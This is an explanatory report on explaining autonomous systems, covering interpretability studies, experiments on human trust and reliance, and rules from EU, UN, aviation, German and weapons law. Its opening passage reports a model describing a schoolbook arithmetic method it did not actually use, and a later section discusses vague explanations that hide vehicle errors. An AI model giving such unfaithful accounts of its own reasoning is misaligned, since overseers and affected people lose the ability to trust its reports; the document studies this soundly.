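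Other methods trace how signals combine inside a language model. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with remembered arithmetic facts. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one, and nothing in that explanation would have given a reader reason to doubt it.

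Such analyses take a lot of expert work, so several groups have built tools that turn internal signals into readable descriptions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on mistakes that models make in normal use. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", Gemma misread it in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

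The researchers then had another AI system predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the three tools than from the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and auditors had to find it. In the new tests, the tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Descriptions from the tool that describes signals in free text explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases in which the edit changed the behaviour.

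Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training models on the outcomes of thousands of such edits. The models became better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including in kinds of test they hadn't seen in training. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. An investigator who has the exact network and inputs behind a past decision doesn't need the prediction, because she can make the edit and run the network again.

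## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who receives it. A passenger may not understand it, or it may convince a remote operator to approve a crossing she should have refused. Researchers test for these effects in experiments, usually with simulators or videos, and the results depend heavily on which outcome they measure.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical measure |
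|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person knows what the system is doing, why, and what it will probably do next | Questions with right and wrong answers |
| Trust | The person expects the system to help her reach her goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable | A questionnaire |
| Reliance | The person follows the system's advice or leaves a task to it | The share of advice she accepts |
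| Appropriate reliance | The person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice | Separate counts for right and wrong advice |
| Satisfaction | The person likes the explanation | A rating, for example from 0 to 10 |

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and Omeiza and colleagues adopted this definition in their 2021 survey of explanations in driving. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, and people sometimes rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice.

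A good way to test people's understanding is to pause their task and question them. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 volunteers supervised two ground robots in a simulation that paused five times so they could answer questions about what they had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next. Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier but less reliable.

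### When more trust is a bad result

Suppose a remote operator reviews 100 proposals from the shuttle to pass a parked vehicle. Ninety are safe, and in the other ten the shuttle has missed someone coming the other way. The company then adds explanations, and the operator finds them so reassuring that she approves everything:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe proposals approved (of 90) | 78 | 90 |
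| Unsafe proposals approved (of 10) | 4 | 10 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 84 | 90 |

The operator's accuracy rises from 84% to 90%, and she would probably report more trust. But the shuttle now makes six additional dangerous crossings and twelve fewer needless waits. Trust helps only to the extent that the system deserves it, and an explanation that raises trust equally for good and bad proposals removes the protection the operator was there to provide.

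*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who make decisions with advice from AI. It calls accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*. Sixteen of the studies measured the accuracy of final decisions. By that measure, the explanations in the example would have looked successful.

Some studies use a stricter method, in which participants decide alone, see the AI's advice and then decide again. This distinguishes people who followed the advice from those who had already reached the same answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and *relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first keep their decision when the advice is wrong. However, an operator in a control room would usually see the shuttle's proposal before she had formed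 a view, so she could do worse than the participants in these studies.

Explanations do not reliably help the people who receive them. Raees and Papangelis note frequent reports that explanations cause over-reliance, and they list explanations based on examples or important features as having no effect on appropriate reliance. The interventions that helped include "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept the system's advice.

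*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. On a hard task unrelated to driving, participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% when an explanation was added. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more made more use of its explanations (*r* = .26) and less use of the underlying evidence (*r* = −.29). These correlations are small, but a remote operator who read the shuttle's message instead of looking at the camera picture would be making the same mistake.

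In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people believed that their trust in an autonomous vehicle would improve significantly if it could explain its actions. They may well have been right, but an opinion survey cannot show whether they would notice a bad explanation.

### Right and wrong reasons in a driving simulator

Most driving studies distinguish *what* a vehicle is doing ("braking") from *why* ("a pedestrian is crossing"). According to *When2Talk* (2026), giving the reason can improve understanding and trust compared with describing the action alone. Koo and colleagues tested both kinds of message on drivers in a simulator. According to a summary in *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), people drove more safely when they got both, but preferred to hear only the reason. A company that chose the messages drivers preferred would therefore have picked the less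 safe option.

Kaufman and colleagues then tested what happens when the vehicle drives correctly but its explanation is wrong. They showed 232 people 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated vehicle with spoken and written explanations. Each participant saw nine scenarios in three versions, which differed only in the explanation. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10 and, in one column, how often participants said they would rely on the vehicle instead of taking control.

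| Explanation when the vehicle brakes for a pedestrian | Comfort | Would rely on it | Satisfaction | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | 4.59 | 36.5% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

A wrong reason alone accounted for most of the fall in satisfaction. Wrong descriptions of the action lowered satisfaction and confidence further if the vehicle would have caused an accident by doing what they described.

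Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower too. Doing so is reasonable if the same software steers and writes the explanation, since a vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake later. But the reasons that current driving models write are only loosely connected to the paths they choose, so an explanation could give passengers too little or too much confidence in the driving.

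Participants could also spot these errors easily, because the pedestrian was on the screen. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study, on a different kind of system, in which non-experts tended not to notice wrong explanations. If the shuttle announced that the opposite lane was clear while the van hid the cyclist, passengers could not check the message and would probably rate it as highly as a true one.

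#### Vague explanations

Another way to avoid losing people's confidence is to be vague. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator for three rides of about four minutes each. In one, the explanations were too general to reveal any mistake. They called every moving object that was not a pedestrian a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". In the other two, the explanations were specific and exposed errors, such as a car that the vehicle had taken for a van. None of the errors affected the driving. Participants rated each ride on seven-point scales and could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe:

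| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Participants felt significantly more anxious when half the specific explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. The results show no significant difference in how safe participants felt between the vague ride and either of the specific ones, although the paper's abstract links the vague explanations to feeling less safe.

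This gives companies an awkward incentive to keep explanations vague. An autonomous vehicle that calls everything it detects a "vehicle" sounds the same whether or not it recognises cyclists, and its passengers are no less comfortable. Vagueness may even be kind to a passenger with no controls, since she can do little about a system that confuses vans with cars. One participant in the ride with many errors wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the vehicle's decisions. But for a remote operator, the anxiety could be useful. If a vehicle misidentifies half the objects it detects, she ought to want to intervene, and vague messages would hide the reason to do so.

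#### When to explain

Earlier experiments reviewed in *When2Talk* found that timing, perceived risk and the difficulty of the driving all affect how people judge an explanation. In *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, Papagni and Koeszegi (2022) say people most need explanations when they first meet a robot and when it does something unexpected. They suggest that once a robot has proved reliable, further explanations may be unnecessary or even harmful. The shuttle could therefore tell new passengers what it can and can't do, stay quiet on ordinary stretches and give an explanation when it crosses the line.

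An autonomous system should probably explain its actions without waiting to be asked. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, report that participants in a study with a social robot hesitated to ask it for explanations even though the researchers had told them to. A function that answers "why did you just do that?" might satisfy a transparency standard but rarely be used.

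### Do people prefer explanations that mention goals?

The two small studies that Luckcuck and colleagues cite for this preference do not support a general rule.

In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues asked 30 people to rate explanations from a software agent that cooks pancakes. The agent explained 11 actions in one of three ways: by the goal directly above the action, by the belief that made the action possible, or by what it would do next. Ten people rated each type for usefulness and naturalness. Explanations by goal were rated only slightly higher on average, and the best type depended on the action. For some actions, people rated the next-step explanation higher. Explanations of all the actions seemed to need at least one piece of information besides the goal.

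The other study is *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (Stange and Kopp, 2020). Luckcuck and colleagues describe it as having 38 participants, but Stange and Kopp's own later summary gives 97 for the online study. People watched videos of a robot doing surprising things and then heard it explain itself. Stating the action worked about as well as giving a reason for it. Combining the two worked better than either, but Stange and Kopp acknowledged that this may have been only because the combined explanations were longer and more detailed. A fair test would compare explanations of equal length.

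Both studies also relied on ratings. A rover operator who rates "I want to read every waypoint" as a natural explanation might still be unable to predict where the rover will go when an aisle is blocked.

### People supervising robots and drones

The results for operators are more encouraging, perhaps because studies of operators more often record decisions. In a typical experiment, a program recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B, and the participant chooses one. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a display that shows how the program weighted each vehicle's capabilities and how the two vehicles compare.

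In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad, sped up their correct decisions, lowered their perceived workload and raised their trust. Adding information about the program's confidence in its advice did not improve accuracy. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes a study in which people correctly accepted more good proposals and correctly rejected more bad ones. This matters because blind trust would have increased the acceptances but reduced the rejections.

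These displays show the reasons for a choice in a form that people can compare with the task in front of them. A shuttle operator could make that comparison using a camera picture with the hidden part of the lane shaded, but not using a message that the lane "appears clear".

More information does not always help, though. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of driving systems that fail without warning, drivers reported better awareness when the display added one type of information than when it added none or combined that type with another. The sample was small. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that touch cues raised participants' self-rated awareness without adding to their workload, compared with a purely visual display. Participants found aerial vehicles harder to monitor than ground vehicles.

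The number of vehicles an operator supervises also matters. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised 5, 10 and then 15 simulated drones. Their average workload rose from 4.17 to 5.83 and then 6.33 on the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 to 10, and they became less aware of what was going on. Each drone also completed less inspection work. In pilot tests for *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which deals with remote help for vehicles at roadworks, four requests at once were already very demanding. An operator with ten shuttles would spend all her time listening if each gave her one six-second explanation a minute.

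### Approving a manoeuvre in seconds

A short explanation saves time in an emergency, but Papagni and Koeszegi point out that in a rescue it must still contain the vital information. They do not measure how long people need to act on it.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, come closest. In a simulator, a car suggested how to handle a possible collision, an overtaking manoeuvre or a choice of route, and drivers pressed a key to accept or reject the suggestion. In an earlier questionnaire, 315 people had rated how much they would gain or lose from each outcome. Zhang and colleagues used these ratings to calculate the best score a driver could expect, given the car's accuracy, and compared it with the score for drivers' actual choices.

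Fifty-four drivers who had as long as they liked fell 15.4% short of the best score. Another 54 had a time limit, which started only when the car had finished speaking:

| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |

Drivers fell back on simple rules when they had less time. In the collision task they followed the car's suggestion more often, and in the other two tasks they more often took the cautious option whatever the car suggested. One driver said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear."

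An operator who has to approve the shuttle's crossing at this speed would therefore probably refuse too often. Refusing does little harm if the shuttle only has to wait behind the van. If the shuttle is already in the opposite lane and proposes to swerve, she would probably agree. A log entry that she "approved" or "refused" the manoeuvre would be poor evidence that she had judged it.

A longer explanation leaves the operator less time to act. "The van ahead appears parked, so waiting won't help. The other lane appears clear" has 14 words and takes about 5.6 seconds to say, during which a shuttle at 25 km/h travels 39 metres. If the operator had only 2.5 seconds in total, she would hear about six words and miss the part about the other lane.

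The best solution is to stop the shuttle first, so that the remote operator has time to take in a detailed explanation and look at the cameras. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out a procedure in which the vehicle notifies the operator of a problem while it carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The operator then assesses the situation and, if she is assisting instead of driving remotely, confirms a path and watches the vehicle follow it.

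Even then, the facts can go out of date during the shuttle's 5.6-second message. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers 31 metres in that time, about half the clear view that a cautious passing rule might require. The approval should therefore expire after a few seconds, or the shuttle should check the lane again before it moves.

When stopping is impossible, the message should give the fact most likely to change the operator's mind. "Pass van? Only 20 metres visible" is more useful than a reason in favour of passing, because the shuttle is already proposing to pass. This recommendation follows from the operator's role, but none of these experiments tested it. A study of eight drivers by Zhang and colleagues does suggest that warnings should be selective. Drivers reached 79.0% of the best score when the car beeped only in situations where people tend to decide badly, compared with 40.5% when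 it always beeped and 29.0% when it never did. With so few participants, the size of the difference is unreliable.

If a vehicle has to act within half a second, it would be more honest to treat the action as autonomous. The operator can approve the rule in advance and review the decision later, when she has time for the full explanation.

### The limits of simulator studies with volunteers

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Kaufman and colleagues' participants had an average age of 23.6, and some were students earning course credit. In one experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates chose uncrewed vehicles for 150 missions. Trained operators could do better than novices because they know the system's weaknesses, or worse because they have stopped checking after months of good advice. A session of about an hour cannot show which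 is true. In the ride with the most errors in Omeiza and colleagues' study, every second explanation was wrong, whereas a real operator might approve thousands of sound proposals before receiving an unsound one.

Studies with experienced people tend to be small. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) reports a trial in which 14 people, most with extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, used an interface for giving such vehicles commands. The study examined usability and acceptance, so it doesn't show whether the participants would have caught a wrong proposal. Researchers could find out by inserting staged errors into the routine training of working operators and counting how many of the errors the operators approve.

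Volunteers also know that nobody will get hurt. The injured cyclist reads her explanation weeks later, in pain or out of work, from a company she may be about to sue. She might want an admission of fault or evidence for a claim more than a clear sentence about a parked van. Researchers cannot predict her reaction from the ratings of people who watched a vehicle drive perfectly for thirty seconds. Interviews with people who have been in collisions would be a better start.

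A court has to decide whether an explanation is true and what legal consequences follow. It can hear opposing experts and compare the explanation with the vehicle's records, while participants in these studies received only a message and a rating scale. Experiments with mock juries could at least test whether jurors still believe a fluent but false explanation after hearing the experts and seeing the records.

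## What regulators and operators demand

Most legal duties to explain an autonomous system apply well before any accident, although a court can make a company produce evidence after one. The shuttle's manufacturer has to explain the design to an approval authority before the shuttle carries passengers. On the road, the shuttle may have to give a remote supervisor information about a manoeuvre it proposes. After the cyclist's fall, the manufacturer or the operating company may have to answer to a regulator, a court or the cyclist.

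The cyclist has the weakest right to an explanation. An approval authority can find out in detail how the shuttle is meant to deal with parked vans, but the cyclist may have no right to learn why it passed this one.

### Explaining the design before approval

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of automated driving system before vehicles that use it go on sale. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer submits a documentation package that explains the system's functions, safety concept and *control strategies*. A control strategy is a plan for keeping the vehicle safe in particular conditions, such as heavy rain, an imminent collision or the edge of the operational design domain. The shuttle's manufacturer would have to explain, for instance, when the shuttle waits behind a parked vehicle and when it passes.

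The package must also list the system's inputs and describe how each one affects its behaviour. If the shuttle has a separate planner, an engineer can write that the planner is more likely to pass when more of the opposite lane is visible. An end-to-end network takes in too many pixels for anyone to describe the effect of each, so its manufacturer would probably treat the front camera as a single input and write that it affects steering and braking, which is true of almost any driverless vehicle. The regulation requires brief documentation and doesn't specify how informative the descriptions must be.

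The authority then spot-checks whether the argument for the safety concept is "understandable and logical" and whether the manufacturer has built what it described. It also tests selected functions on a track, and the results must match the description, including the control strategies. Testers simulate faults in individual units and compare the vehicle's reactions with the hazard analysis.

This is the closest the regulation comes to testing faithfulness, but it compares a description with behaviour, and different causes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the manufacturer writes that the shuttle waits whenever it can see less than 60 metres of the opposite lane, and on the track it waits behind a row of tall vans. A network that had only learned to wait behind tall vehicles would pass the same test. The authority could tell the two apart by parking a low car just before a bend. A shuttle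 that followed the written strategy would wait behind the car, while the network would overtake it. The regulation allows extra scenarios like this but doesn't require the authority to look for them.

The manufacturer must also show that the driving system meets ethical requirements. Like German law, the regulation puts human life first and forbids the system to weight people by their personal characteristics. The system must also not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants, which matters to the cyclist because a company has a commercial reason to favour its passengers. The authority therefore receives an ethical basis for the design. The manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis confidential, and the regulation allows the authority, but not the cyclist, to inspect it.

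The regulation also suggests that manufacturers could treat an overall risk of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation as acceptable. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each ran ten hours a day would operate for 3.65 million hours a year, so the expected number of deaths at that level would be 0.365 a year, or about one every 2.7 years. This figure can help to justify putting the fleet on the road but not a particular crossing, because a fleet can stay within its limit while one of its shuttles does something indefensible.

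The European Commission's March 2026 amendment left the duty to explain unchanged, but it required manufacturers to make safety management arrangements with any organisation involved in deploying the system, which could include the shuttle's operating company.

### The safety case

The UN regulation that vehicle regulators approved in June 2026 relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary from the law firm Covington, the manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed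 tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* says that the companion global text similarly contains general rules, for example that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no numerical performance limits.

Suppose one claim in the shuttle's safety case is that passing parked vehicles does not put oncoming cyclists at unreasonable risk. The argument is that the shuttle pulls out only when it can see 60 metres of clear road, and is back in its own lane before a cyclist can reach it. A pass takes 30 metres at 25 km/h. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers 24 metres in that time, so together they cover 54 of the 60 metres. The evidence might be track tests and recordings from the route.

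The argument depends on the cyclist's assumed speed. At 25 km/h, when the motor on an ordinary electric bicycle in the EU must cut out, she covers 30 metres, which leaves no margin. At 30 km/h she covers 36 metres, and the shuttle would have needed a view of 66 metres. A reviewer who asks how fast people cycle on that street can find the weakness before anyone gets hurt, and an investigator can later compare an injured cyclist's speed with the assumed speed.

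A safety case can therefore supply much of the ethical basis for a crossing, because it sets out why the manufacturer considered such crossings acceptable. It is a poor guide to the rationale for a particular crossing, because it would still contain the 60-metre rule even if the planner ignored that rule on the day of the fall.

Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard of the competent and careful driver, whether they use data about real drivers, a model of good behaviour or a combination. The choice could matter to the cyclist. If most drivers on her street pull out with a view of 40 metres, and a manufacturer based the standard on their behaviour without filtering out the careless ones, the shuttle's 60 metres could look generous.

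According to Sidley, once vehicles are in service, the global text requires manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards. Manufacturers must also supply information that helps people interpret the recorder's data. These duties come closer to explaining a particular event, but the explanation goes to an authority.

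#### Where the UN rules stand

The UN regulation is in the six-month objection period that began with the UN notice, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote in June. Once it takes effect, authorities in the countries that apply it will review safety cases as part of vehicle approval.

The companion text, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country next starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and gives written reasons if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards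 have to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with an open-ended safety argument. Inside Global Tech reported in May that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force.

### Explanations for aviation authorities and crews

In a 2026 statement, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes transparency and explainability in terms of what people who use, run or oversee a system must know about its purpose, results, assumptions and limits of reliability. How much detail they get should depend on the safety risk and the conditions of use. A maintenance team and a pilot with a few seconds to react would therefore get different explanations of the same fault.

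EASA's most detailed objectives are in its concept papers on AI, which are guidance for companies seeking approval. Issue 02, from 2024, separates explanations for the people who operate a system from those for engineers, certifiers and investigators. For operators, a company should make explanations clear and unambiguous, match the level of detail to the task and the user's expertise, and time them to fit the urgency of the situation. Operators should also be able to ask for more. For engineers, certifiers and investigators, the company should identify who needs an explanation and keep the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

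Under Issue 02, the company is also expected to ensure that an explanation is valid. This is much closer to a demand for faithfulness than a requirement that the user find the explanation helpful would be. If a system advises a pilot to divert and gives a storm ahead as the reason, the company should be able to show that the storm affected the advice. It could do so by removing the storm from the input and checking whether the advice changes.

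The latest version, Proposed Issue 03, went out for a ten-week consultation. According to EASA, it builds on Issue 02 and adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. The objectives for clear wording and good timing help a pilot in the cockpit, but if nobody is supervising a cargo drone when it diverts, the important objective is to keep data for a later explanation.

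A separate proposal from 2025 would turn the agency's general approach into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, in the aviation trade press, reports that the framework includes explainability and sorts AI systems by how much authority they have and how they affect safety. A system that only highlights other aircraft on a display would thus face lighter demands than one that can change course by itself. A second proposal would link the framework to existing aviation rules.

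### The nuclear operator's safety case

In the UK's nuclear industry, the main duty falls on the operator, the company that holds the site licence. It has to produce safety cases for what it does on the site, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses them. The regulator's assessment principles call for safety cases to be accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for their purpose. The waste store's operator therefore has to defend the use of the inspection rover, even though the manufacturer may know far more about the rover's software.

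Matt Luckcuck and other researchers worked with staff from the regulator on *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), which deals with hazardous workplaces. The principles supplement existing standards and are not law. Under them, autonomous components should be as transparent and verifiable as possible, tasks should be clearly defined, and engineers should be able to trace requirements through the design into the finished system.

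"As possible" is a high standard for the rover's choice of waypoints, because engineers can build that part from explicit beliefs and plans and check it exhaustively. It may be a low standard for the network that recognises obstacles, because a supplier could argue, sometimes correctly, that no more transparent method recognises a storage drum as reliably. The operator then has to explain in the safety case why the rover remains safe when the network is wrong, for example because a separate bumper switch cuts the motors on contact.

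The principles mostly concern the rationale engineers built into the system. They don't give an injured worker a right to an explanation of what the rover did.

### A supervisor who has to decide

In Germany, a driverless vehicle that has stopped because it could continue only by breaking traffic law must send its supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and data for judging the situation before it continues. This requirement is in section 1e(2), number 4, of the Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. Section 1f requires the supervisor to assess the proposal and release the vehicle to carry it out if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.

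Under these conditions, the amount of information matters. If the shuttle sends the message "Pass the van?" and a blurred picture, she can't judge the situation, so she has no duty to approve. A live view of the opposite lane, with the part behind the van shaded, might be better.

The shuttle does not have to give its reason for preferring this manoeuvre to another. That is defensible, because the supervisor makes the decision and can explain it later. But the law doesn't specify whether she should see raw sensor data or the software's interpretation of them. Suppose the shuttle's perception software has missed the cyclist. A supervisor who receives the camera picture may spot the cyclist, but one who receives only a diagram of detected objects will see an empty lane and approve the crossing. The diagram would accurately show the information the planner had, so she would repeat the planner's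 mistake.

Section 1e also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and to refuse those that would endanger people. It doesn't require the vehicle to explain the refusal. If she orders the shuttle to pass the van and it doesn't move, she may not know whether it has detected a cyclist or developed a fault.

The vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, which would show that a supervisor approved the crossing at 10:42. The keeper does not have to store her reasons or the picture she based them on.

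### Weapons

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

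A status message such as "Target acquired" could tell an operator what the weapon is doing without telling her why the software classed a vehicle as a target. The directive treats location mainly as a limit on the weapon, which has to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. An investigator could use those limits to judge whether a strike happened in the wrong place, but not to identify which component caused it. The ethical basis comes from the law of war and the commander's orders, and the directive doesn't require the machine to state it.

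International talks have not yet produced a binding duty to explain either, and no treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the convention's members instructed a group of experts to work out elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Drafts have centred on human judgement and control.

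The campaign group Article 36 wants a treaty to rule out systems whose workings people can't effectively understand or explain. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes this as a legal requirement, which governments could apply when they review a new weapon and courts could use when they assess an attack. The group borrows the idea from civilian rules on automated decisions, which treat explicability both as a property of the system and as part of the response to people it harms.

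This would be a stricter rule than any of those for vehicles, but it would be hard to apply to a weapon that steers by an explicit plan and recognises tanks with a neural network. Whether the weapon passed would depend on whether the manufacturer had to explain only the plan or each recognition as well. The proposal is strongest if it requires both, because mistaking a bus for a tank is the error that most needs explaining.

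### Whether the AI Act reaches vehicles and aircraft

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires them to log events automatically. Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

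The EU AI Act's duties only partly cover the rationale for a system's actions. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability could have little to write. Article 12 logs may help someone locate a fault, depending on what they contain. The Act doesn't define when an explanation is faithful.

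Most of this doesn't apply directly to the shuttle. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI from nearly all of the Act when it is in products that fall under certain older EU laws, including those on vehicle approval. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules. The Commission used its power to write such rules for the March 2026 changes to the driverless vehicle regulation, but the recitals to those changes don't mention the AI Act. An authority therefore still relies on the vehicle regulation to get an explanation of the shuttle's control strategies.

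Article 108 of the EU AI Act brings the Act's requirements into aviation rules, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to them. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

The duties cover some software agents, such as one that screens job applicants or decides whether a person gets credit. Under the 2024 text, they apply to uses like these from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so a company needs to check the current consolidated text before relying on either pair of dates.

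### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Article 86 of the AI Act is one of the few provisions that entitle the person affected by a decision to an explanation. That person can ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system with one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

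An applicant rejected by a screening agent could use Article 86, but the cyclist could not, because a driverless shuttle isn't on the list. The article also excludes AI safety components that manage critical infrastructure, including road traffic, so she would have no right under it to an explanation if a city's traffic control system had sent the shuttle down her street.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from the same date, 2 August 2026. It is not in the chapter that the Commission proposed to postpone, but it depends on that chapter to determine which systems are high-risk.

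EU data protection law contains an older right to an explanation. A person subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the assessment worked.

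The court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

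The phrase "actually applied" is the clearest requirement in any of these laws that explanations be faithful. Suppose an agent refuses a phone contract because the applicant has moved house three times, but the company tells her that her income was too low. The explanation is plausible, but it violates the judgment. She could ask for a contrastive answer, such as "With only one change of address, you would have got the contract." Engineers can check that answer by changing the address history and running the agent again.

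The cyclist probably couldn't use this right against the shuttle's operator. The camera images may contain personal data about her, but a decision to brake isn't clearly the kind of automated decision about a person that the law covers, such as a credit refusal. She might well get copies of the images under the general right of access without getting an explanation of the crossing.

### When a company can't explain itself in court

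The new Product Liability Directive gives the cyclist a better chance of succeeding in her claim. It covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products that come onto the EU market after 9 December 2026. If the shuttle was already in service by then, the older rules apply.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way. The defendant might then have to accompany a file of raw network activity with an explanation that her lawyer can follow.

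Article 10 requires the claimant to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but eases her task with presumptions. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The EU's vehicle regulation may help the cyclist, because it requires driving systems to anticipate critical situations involving vulnerable road users, even when something hides them from view. If the shuttle pulled out although the van blocked most of the opposite lane, she could argue that it did not meet this requirement.

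The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology is so complicated that proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, but not by saying that nobody can tell why the machine crossed. Choosing an opaque network can therefore put a company at a legal disadvantage.

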